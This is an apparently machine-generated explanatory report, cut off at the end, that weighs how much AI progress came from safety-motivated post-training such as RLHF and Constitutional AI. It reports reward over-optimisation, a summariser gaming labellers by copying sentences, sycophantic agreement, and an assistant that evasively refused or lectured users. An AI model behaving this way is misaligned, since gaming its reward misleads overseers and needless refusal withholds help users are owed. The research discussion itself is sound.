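# How much AI progress came from safety-motivated techniques: the evidence and its limits

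## What does it mean to credit a gain to a safety technique?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and most large chatbots since have been trained with some version of it. The researchers who adapted it to modern neural networks were in large part working on AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want without causing harm. Safety researchers also helped develop several related methods, including training on judgements from other models and training on deliberately provocative prompts.

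People disagree about how much of the progress in language models came from safety-motivated techniques. Some argue that safety researchers made AI products better and so brought dangerous systems closer. Others reply that simpler training would have done almost as well, or that somebody else would soon have invented the same methods. An older complaint is that making a model safe makes it worse. These positions are hard to compare because a claim like "RLHF produced this gain" leaves open which gain is meant, what it is measured against, and whether it would have happened anyway.

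### From base model to product

Developers first train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but hasn't been trained to answer questions. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) includes an example in which two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

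Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a usable product. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. Comparisons come next. A labeller reads two answers and marks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, ties the numbers to the choices:

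P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a labeller prefers. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that labellers made.

In RLHF proper, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a stand-in for human judgement, so developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

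R = r(answer) − β · log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities of the answer under the current and starting models, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Other methods change the source of the judgement. With AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of a person, often guided by written principles. A critique model points out flaws in an answer so that a person or another model can judge it better. Red-teaming data consists of prompts written to provoke harmful behaviour, together with the model's answers or corrected ones, and developers use it for training or testing. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, such as a maths result or code that must pass a test. This last method makes up a growing share of post-training, so some gains may be due to it rather than to the others.

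### Where RLHF came from

Learning from preferences is older than the safety field's interest in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites work going back to at least 2009 and describes its algorithm as the same basic approach as that of two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues. Earlier systems handled small problems with hand-coded features. The 2017 team, split between OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. On the robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. With 900 more, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a formula for.

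"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives both a practical and a safety reason for its method. Many real tasks have no scoring rule that anyone can write down, so a method that doesn't need one would let machine learning be used on more tasks. A system trained on a rough scoring rule may also satisfy the rule without doing what the person wants, a difficulty the paper links to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems".

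Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They called the work "important both from a capability and safety perspective". They saw it as relevant to safety because schemes such as debate, in which people supervise advanced systems through conversation, depend on language. With only 5,000 comparisons, they trained GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully or vividly, and labellers preferred the results to the untuned model's at least 86% of the time. When they removed the penalty for straying from the original model, GPT-2 wrote gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

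A year later, the same group published a result with obvious commercial promise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human summaries. The researchers described their methods as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". They also found that optimising too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse, until its scores ran opposite to labellers' preferences. They proposed training AI systems to help people evaluate summaries, an idea later put into practice with critique models.

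The gap between 61% and 43% may not be due to RLHF alone. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the difference between feedback and imitation at the 6.7-billion-parameter size. A more serious problem is that the feedback data took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the researchers could not afford a baseline in which labellers spent the same effort writing good summaries for a model to imitate. The study therefore compares RLHF plus a lot of new, closely supervised human work with training on summaries that Reddit users had already written. This evidence doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the labour.

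### Safe by motive, by content or by effect

All three papers describe their methods as safety techniques, at least in part, but a better summary of a Reddit post has nothing to do with safety. A method can be called a safety technique because of its developers' motive, the content of its data, or its effect on the model. A company worried only about its reputation can still compile data about safety, such as refused requests for bomb recipes, and developers interested only in sales can still make a model safer by training it to leak fewer secrets.

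In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) illustrate how far these can diverge. They trained four open models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from a public dataset that Anthropic, an AI company founded with safety as its stated aim, had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They tested each model before training, after SFT, and after preference training. For preference training they used either PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, or DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

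Machine ethics improved by 31% on average, and toxicity hardly changed. But agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%, and leakage of private information rose by 12%. So a dataset collected partly for safety, used with a method developed partly for safety, made these models worse on most of the study's measures of trustworthiness.

The improvement in ethics may be smaller than it looks. The 31% is a relative fall in the share of wrong acts that the models failed to condemn, from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The test asked whether each of 983 acts was against human morality, and the correct answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, yes was the biased answer. Li and colleagues suggest that bias rose because training on helpfulness makes models more inclined to agree with users. But a model that says yes more often would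 also score better on ethics, so the same tendency could explain both results.

The declines are also hard to attribute to a single technique. SFT caused most of the worsening in bias and truthfulness, while PPO and DPO caused most of the extra leakage. The models were small, dated from 2023, and were trained on one dataset. Li and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

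Credit goes to people, so motive is the useful criterion for assigning it. A technique is safety-motivated if its developers said that making AI safe or aligned was a main reason for the work, regardless of the technique's later effects.

### The alignment tax

The complaint that safety makes models worse has a name. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the narrow sense it is a subtraction, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write out formally. In words:

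alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after alignment training

Suppose a model scores 62 on a test of general ability and drops to 58 after alignment training. The tax is 62 − 58 = 4 points. If it climbs to 67 instead, the tax is 62 − 67 = −5 points, and researchers speak of a negative alignment tax. (Both cases are invented.)

The choice of baseline can determine whether a technique appears to help or hurt. Suppose the model that ended at 67 had reached 70 after instruction tuning, before RLHF. Alignment training as a whole raised the score by 5 points from the base model, but RLHF lowered it by 3 from the instruction-tuned model. Both figures are correct, so people who want to praise or condemn RLHF can each choose the one that suits them. Published work is not always consistent about the baseline. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to the pre-trained model, but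 they run their experiments on versions of Llama and Qwen that Meta and Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

Where a tax does appear, Sun and colleagues attribute part of it to interference, in which the changes that make a model safer disturb parameters that its older skills depend on. They add that poor data, badly set refusal thresholds and the choice of benchmark can also contribute.

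Safety techniques can take resources and delay release as well as lower test scores. Jan Leike, who then ran OpenAI's alignment team, separates these effects in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. He calls the lower scores the performance tax, the spending on researchers' time, computing and labellers' pay the development tax, and the delay between having a base model and having a product the time-to-deployment tax. He roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used RLHF model, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and he thought that by the time he wrote, the team could do the same work in three.

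Leike also proposes measuring the performance tax in compute rather than points, as the extra compute needed to run the aligned model so that it gets back to the old score. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike writes 40%, which counts all four answers instead of the three additional ones.) Compute can be converted into money, which matters to a customer choosing between two suppliers. He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

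He adds that standard benchmarks don't measure usability. The alignment tax there was already strongly negative, he says, because most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. A method can therefore lower a model's benchmark scores while making it a much better product.

### What improved, and how much credit is due

User preference, benchmark score and underlying ability are different outcomes. Ziegler and colleagues reported an early case in which all three diverged. They trained GPT-2 in several ways to summarise news articles, then compared the summaries. Their benchmark was ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between a model's summary and a human-written one.

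| Training added to GPT-2 | Average ROUGE score | Articles on which labellers preferred the RLHF-only summary | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 91% | 6 |
| Supervised only | 31.1 | 80% | 19 |
| RLHF only | 28.7 | – | 29 |
| Supervised, then RLHF | 31.6 | 74% | 20 |

Among the models, labellers clearly preferred the one trained only with RLHF, though it ranked third on ROUGE. It copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to its summaries by 60% to 40%. The paper suggests that labellers may have been checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries true, which has some value, but it isn't learning to summarise.

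Ability is the hardest of these outcomes to establish. A score can rise because training taught the model something new, or because of elicitation, which makes an ability the base model already has easier to use. Lambert thinks post-training works mainly through elicitation and cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. The example shows how much post-training can matter, but either new learning or elicitation could have produced the gain. Lambert rejects the stronger claim that alignment teaches only format and style, because reinforcement learning on maths problems raises base models' scores across a range of reasoning tests.

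Once the outcome is settled, the size of the credit still depends on the question. To measure what a technique added to one model, researchers use an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and holds the rest fixed. A technique's share among several is harder to determine because it can depend on the order in which they are counted. In the table, RLHF added 8.1 ROUGE points to untouched GPT-2 but only 0.5 to the model that had already had supervised training. The two methods together gained 11.0 points, so RLHF's share was 74% if counted first and 5% if counted last. Averaging the two orders gives 39%, but that is only a convention. (The supervised training also used far more data than the 60,000 comparisons behind RLHF, and the authors warn that results varied between runs.) Some researchers convert improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training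 compute would have to grow to match them. This puts unlike techniques on one scale, but their shares still depend on the order.

A technique's counterfactual effect is the progress that would have been missing if safety researchers had not developed it. An ablation cannot measure this, because it removes a component from a model but doesn't show whether someone else would have developed the technique. If another laboratory would have published the same method eighteen months later, the safety researchers' contribution was eighteen months of earlier use, however large the gain on any one model. Another laboratory might have developed instruction tuning anyway, since researchers at Google were working on their own version at about the same time as OpenAI.

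## Does RLHF raise test scores?

Labellers preferred the news summaries of the GPT-2 model trained only with RLHF, although it had mostly learned to copy sentences from the articles. User preference is therefore not enough to show that RLHF has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it makes models more capable. Since 2021, several groups have given models the same tests before and after training. Their results depend mostly on the model's size and on how much help the base model gets with the test.

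### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic began with a much simpler method than RLHF, putting a long prompt before every question (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had any tests to tune it on. It did not change the models' weights. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, so the team could see how the prompt's effect varied with size.

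On two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, small models scored markedly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored noticeably better. The models used for these tests had extra training on code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. This is weak evidence of harm, because changing the layout of the Lambada questions moved the scores by much more than the prompt did.

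A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested RLHF itself on models in the same range of sizes. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and picked the more helpful of two replies. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The team trained the models on these choices and averaged each model's scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

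After RLHF, small models scored worse on a wide range of tests, a loss the paper calls a "severe" tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no solved examples, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. On few-shot tests, where the prompt includes some solved examples, RLHF left the large models' scores about the same.

The few-shot result weakens the case for a negative tax. A question on its own gives a base model little indication that the text is a quiz or what form the answer should take, and a few examples provide that information. If the examples also remove RLHF's advantage, much of that advantage probably came from recognising the task rather than from knowing more.

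The contrast between small and large models may partly reflect the study's methods. Bai and colleagues collected nearly all their feedback from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the largest model best. They also listed the answer choices in multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

Results on coding were similar. Bai and colleagues took models that already had extra training in Python and gave them ordinary RLHF, with hardly any code in the feedback. HumanEval scores generally fell for smaller models and rose for larger ones. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the team tried ten sampling settings before and after RLHF and kept the best score each time. The RLHF version scored higher whether it had one attempt at each problem or 100. But the gains were modest, and a base code model with a couple of code examples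 in its prompt scored slightly higher than the RLHF version. When the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF gave no advantage.

The paper's answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models is "an almost-categorical no", which seems right for these tests. But the few-shot scores and the prompting result don't support the stronger claim that RLHF makes large models more capable.

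### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the same kind of comparison for a much stronger model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after post-training. The average score barely changed, but scores on some exams rose or fell considerably.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base GPT-4 | After RLHF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
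| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.3 |

Scores rose on thirteen exams and fell on fifteen after RLHF. Some of these changes amount to only a few questions, so the rises in chemistry and physics and the falls in calculus and economics may not reflect a pattern. The AMC 12, for example, has 25 questions, so its 12-point rise is three more right answers. Treating the 28 exams as a random sample gives a standard error of about 1.3 points on the average change. The results are compatible with no effect, and also with a real average gain or loss of two points.

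OpenAI's prompts for these questions included solved examples, with explanations, from a similar exam. Base GPT-4 therefore had the kind of help that let Anthropic's large base models match their RLHF versions, and it also matched its post-trained version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI's post-training also included supervised data, and some of the reward came from GPT-4 itself, which classified answers according to written rules about when to refuse.

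Examples don't fully solve the problem with free-response questions. OpenAI posed these as plain requests, and a base model may continue writing the exam instead of answering it. A low score would then show that the model failed to follow an instruction, but would be weak evidence of how much chemistry it knows. OpenAI said it was difficult to compare the two models fairly on these questions and gave no before-and-after scores. This gap is important because customers mostly ask for written answers, not multiple-choice ones.

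RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Before RLHF, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained any of the questions. Anthropic's large models had also improved on this test after RLHF, and the gains grew with model size. The small open models that Li and colleagues trained got worse at avoiding misconceptions, so size may matter here too, although the training methods also differed.

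The GPT-4 Technical Report says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". When a well-calibrated model gives its answers an 80% probability, about 80% of them are right. Base GPT-4 came close to this on part of MMLU. Exam scores don't measure the loss of calibration, because a model can choose the same answer with a much worse estimate of its chance of being right. OpenAI measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the four answer letters, which chatbot users never see. The loss matters to developers who want to use such probabilities to flag doubtful answers.

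### A tax in a small model, and a way to reduce it

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found a marked tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first instruction-tuned it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data, mainly with a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on the chosen answers. They measured the tax relative to the instruction-tuned model, so it excludes any gains or losses from the first step.

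As the reward rose during training, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A team that tested only common sense and stopped training early could have reported that the same run improved scores.

The best remedy they found was remarkably simple. They took the weights from before and after RLHF and averaged them:

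θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Setting α = 0 gives the instruction-tuned model, and α = 1 gives the RLHF model. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in the two models. The interpolation requires no further training.

Averaging gave up some of the reward gained through RLHF, as did the other remedies in the main comparison. But it balanced reward and test scores better than nearly all of them, including early stopping and penalties for changing the weights. It also worked much better than the usual penalty for departing from the starting model's answers. On two of the three groups of tests, averaging beat mixing pretraining text into RLHF, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The paper's introduction and results section differ on which two. Even the largest amount of added text was only about 0.03% of the model's original pretraining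 data, so it may not have covered many skills.

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified mathematical model in which each network relies on a set of features, any of which can fail. The networks from before and after RLHF use partly different features, so their average depends less on any one of them. This should help most where both tasks need similar features, such as good representations of words, which tend to be in the lower layers. When they averaged only the lower layers, reward and test scores both improved. They then developed a version with a separate α for each block of layers, and tested it with PPO and DPO and on the larger Mistral-7B.

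So part of the tax in this model came from how training changed the weights, rather than from a conflict between being helpful and translating French. This fits Sun and colleagues' account of interference. But the result is weak evidence about large models. Bai and colleagues had already warned that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

### Drawing out ability or adding to it

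According to the elicitation account, post-training mostly draws out abilities a large base model already has. The prompting experiments are good evidence for this. Putting fourteen polite conversations in the prompt improved the code written by Anthropic's two largest models, though so few conversations could hardly teach a model Python. None of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request, but Askell and colleagues observed that the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

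Newer evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The base model and all the post-trained ones found at least one right answer for 94–97% of the problems. With a single attempt, the base model solved 56%, and Think, the version trained to write out its reasoning, solved 93%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the knowledge and that post-training made it use that knowledge reliably.

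GSM8K is a poor test of that conclusion, however. Every model reaches at least 94%, which leaves very little room to detect new ability. A model that is right about half the time will usually be right at least once in 16 attempts. The experiment shows that the base model could do most school maths, but it can't settle whether post-training adds ability on problems that the base model never solves.

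Other results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think learned a habit of working through problems in writing. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models. When the researchers made Think answer without writing out its reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on harder geometry problems. This habit could be described as a new skill or as better access to an old one, and the scores are consistent with both descriptions.

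Giving models many attempts can, at least in principle, help separate new ability from elicitation. If training only makes right answers more frequent, the base model should catch up once both models have enough attempts. Anthropic's RLHF coding model stayed ahead even with 100 attempts, which is evidence against pure elicitation, although the gain was modest and a good prompt did as well or better. Karouzos and colleagues cite a contrary 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that base models overtake models trained with verifiable rewards when both get many attempts.

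Prompting also has limits. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompt might only get a model to imitate a blend of its training data, so that it sounds honest but misdescribes its own abilities. Their example was an assistant that implies it can book a flight when it can't.

Going from 56% to 93% is a large gain for someone who asks a question once, whatever the explanation. But the explanation affects how much credit post-training deserves, because other methods can also draw out an ability the base model already has. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the base model raised its GSM8K score by 24 points, about two-thirds of the gap to Think. This uses much more compute per question, since the model has to generate 16 answers instead of one, but it requires no post-training.

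### Fewer different answers

Voting of this kind helps only when a model's attempts differ. For Think, taking the most common of 16 answers added 0.4 points, because the answers were nearly all the same. Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that models trained with reinforcement learning usually produce a much narrower range of outputs. Recent studies have measured how much variety disappears and when.

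Karouzos and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured variety by how far apart a model's 16 answers to the same prompt were. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Instruct is the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, and RL-Zero is a set of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

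| Version of Olmo 3 | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

Most of the variety was lost at SFT, before any training on preferences. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also compares models stage by stage and finds that outputs are already strikingly similar after SFT. The choice of data appears to matter. Think was trained on answers from only two models. Instruct started from Think's SFT model, was then trained on answers from a wider set of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. DPO, which trains on preferences, then removed much of the recovered variety.

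RLHF therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, though the Olmo study can't rule out that it contributes. Olmo's final stage used verifiable rewards, and none of the models went through the classic procedure with a reward model built from human choices. Comparing only the first and last models gives even less evidence about which training stage is responsible. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from each of the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. When the answers were grouped by shared wording, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the instruct model 3.58. The paper attributes the drop to alignment, by which it means instruction tuning and RLHF together.

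Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety remained when they looked only at correct answers. On HumanEval, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the drop came from removing errors. On maths problems 57–64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions 83% did, so on these tasks the correct answers also became less varied.

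Stories show the trade-off between quality and variety most clearly. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Yet a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes the same trade-off for Llama-3-8B, whose aligned version produces better but more repetitive output than its base version. The usual preference tests don't measure this loss of variety because the judge compares only one story from each model, but a writer who asks for ten ideas will notice it.

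Post-training also seems to make models worse at predicting human behaviour. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models match human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effects are small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap has widened over successive generations of Qwen. Few chatbot users would care, but it is a drawback for researchers who want a model to stand in for survey respondents.

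### What adoption can prove

Some alignment researchers argue that RLHF, a technique from safety research, had a negative tax because it made models more capable. They point out that the leading AI companies all adopted it, probably not out of fear of catastrophe, and argue that a company without it would have lost out to its competitors. GPT-4 after post-training is also both better behaved and far more useful than base GPT-4.

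The claim about usefulness is well supported. On WildBench, a test made from real users' requests, Karouzos and colleagues measured a rise from −2.0 for the Olmo 3 base model to 6.1 for Instruct. But GPT-4's exam average rose by only 0.3 points after RLHF, and its calibration got worse. A company that sells answers would accept those results in exchange for a more useful model, and would probably do so even if the exam average had fallen by three points. Adoption therefore shows that the benefits to customers outweighed the technique's drawbacks, but not that it had no drawbacks or that it improved any underlying ability.

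Whether alignment makes a model less useful also depends on how alignment is defined. If an aligned model is one that does what its user asks, then alignment and usefulness are nearly the same measurement, and aligning a model almost automatically makes it more useful. Anthropic's definition also includes refusing to help people cause harm, which conflicts with helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

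A company could run RLHF with labellers who reward only helpfulness. The resulting model would still provide most of what customers pay for, and it might provide more than a model also trained for harmlessness, because some users dislike refusals. The difference between the two models is the effect of the safety training. We can't infer the size of this effect from companies' adoption of RLHF, since they may have adopted it because the gains in helpfulness outweighed any loss from training for harmlessness.

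## What did AI feedback add?

In AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of people. The best-known version came from Anthropic in December 2022, and its stated motive was largely safety. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argued that as AI systems reach or pass human ability at some tasks, people will need other AI systems to help supervise them. They also wanted to fix Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often refused to answer anything controversial because crowdworkers had rewarded it for dodging harmful questions. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

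### Written principles instead of human labels

The "constitution" is a short list of principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages. One principle is that the model should choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and suggested that a wider group of people should redo them.

The first stage starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it also helps with harmful requests. It receives a prompt written to elicit a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer and rewrite the answer to remove it. The new answer advises against the hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model revises each answer four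 times, each time using a principle drawn at random.

The team did this for 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. The team then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers. The training data also included the helpful model's ordinary answers to another 135,296 prompts, to keep the new model useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually a base model, receives both answers with one of the principles and a multiple-choice question about which is better, A or B. The probabilities it assigns to the two letters become the label, so a close call gets a label near 50/50. The team mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF. People still supplied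 all the preference labels for helpfulness, so the AI replaced them only in judging harm.

Crowdworkers compared the constitutional model with two RLHF models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply, and the team converted more than 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. After the first stage of training alone, the constitutional model was less helpful than both RLHF models. It was more harmless than the helpfulness-only model but less harmless than the other. After reinforcement learning, it was significantly more harmless than both, and also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. A version whose judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing was slightly more harmless still, but slightly less helpful.

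This comparison was biased towards the constitutional model, though. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The RLHF model had learned from earlier harm labels, made by workers who had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. The researchers believe this change in instructions lowered the RLHF model's score. RLHF training also started from a base model, while the constitutional model had already been through its first stage. The better rating could come from clearer instructions or the extra stage as much as from the use of an AI judge.

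On a separate 0-to-4 scale of absolute harmfulness, the RLHF model trained for harmlessness and the constitutional models all became less harmful during training. The constitutional model's most distinctive improvement was that its refusals were almost never evasive and usually explained its objection. With too much training, it became preachy and would tell people who asked about racism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

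The critiques themselves may have added little. When the researchers skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about equally well. The critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents that use tools, cites a 2025 study by Stechly and colleagues for a similar point: simply prompting a model again can account for gains that researchers had attributed to critique. (Models trained specifically to find flaws are a different case.)

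### The same answers, labelled by people and by a model

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it couldn't establish whether AI labels are as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, compare pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, using the data from OpenAI's 2020 study, and giving helpful and harmless replies in conversation, using Anthropic's data. People judged the results.

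| Outcome | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length (SFT model: 64%) | 78% | 91% |
| Estimated cost of one label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

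AI and human labels worked about equally well for training models to write summaries and helpful replies. In direct comparisons with the human-feedback model, people preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

A good deal of the improvement on summaries came from length. Both trained models wrote summaries averaging a little over 160 characters, against 132 for the SFT model. Adjusting the figures to estimate the result for summaries of equal length cuts the lead over an even split by more than half. The cut is about the same for both methods, so they still look equivalent, but each achieved less than the headline figures suggest. Lee and colleagues also tried a dataset of preferences from Stanford and found no meaningful improvement from either kind of feedback after correcting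 for length.

AI labels produced better results than human labels for harmlessness, with a lead of 12 points, even though the reward model trained on them was slightly worse at predicting which reply people had marked as safer (69.7% against 72.1%). The advantage therefore didn't come from closer agreement with the original human labels.

With the same amount of data, AI feedback gave a better model on one task out of three. AI labels could replace human ones in these experiments, but combining the two didn't help. On summaries, the combination beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

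There is a stronger case that AI feedback achieves the same quality for less money. At the estimated prices, labelling all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. The estimate is rough because it uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the system. Neither sum is large for Google, so the time saved may matter more than the money. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI partly so that researchers could change what they were training a model to do without collecting new human labels each time.

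Cheap labels should also let developers use many more of them, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this. They compared equal numbers of labels and suggested collecting far more AI feedback as future work. Their study is good evidence that AI labels cost less, but the benefit of using more of them is inferred from the price.

Lee and colleagues' evidence that the model judges as well as a person is weaker than it appears, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, which are presumably easier. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78% of these pairs, while human labellers agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs. The judge was also biased towards whichever answer came first. When they swapped the order, PaLM 2 L stuck with the same position 18% of the time, and PaLM 2 XS 56% of the time. They dealt with this by asking about each pair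 in both orders and averaging the results.

### Learning from a stronger model

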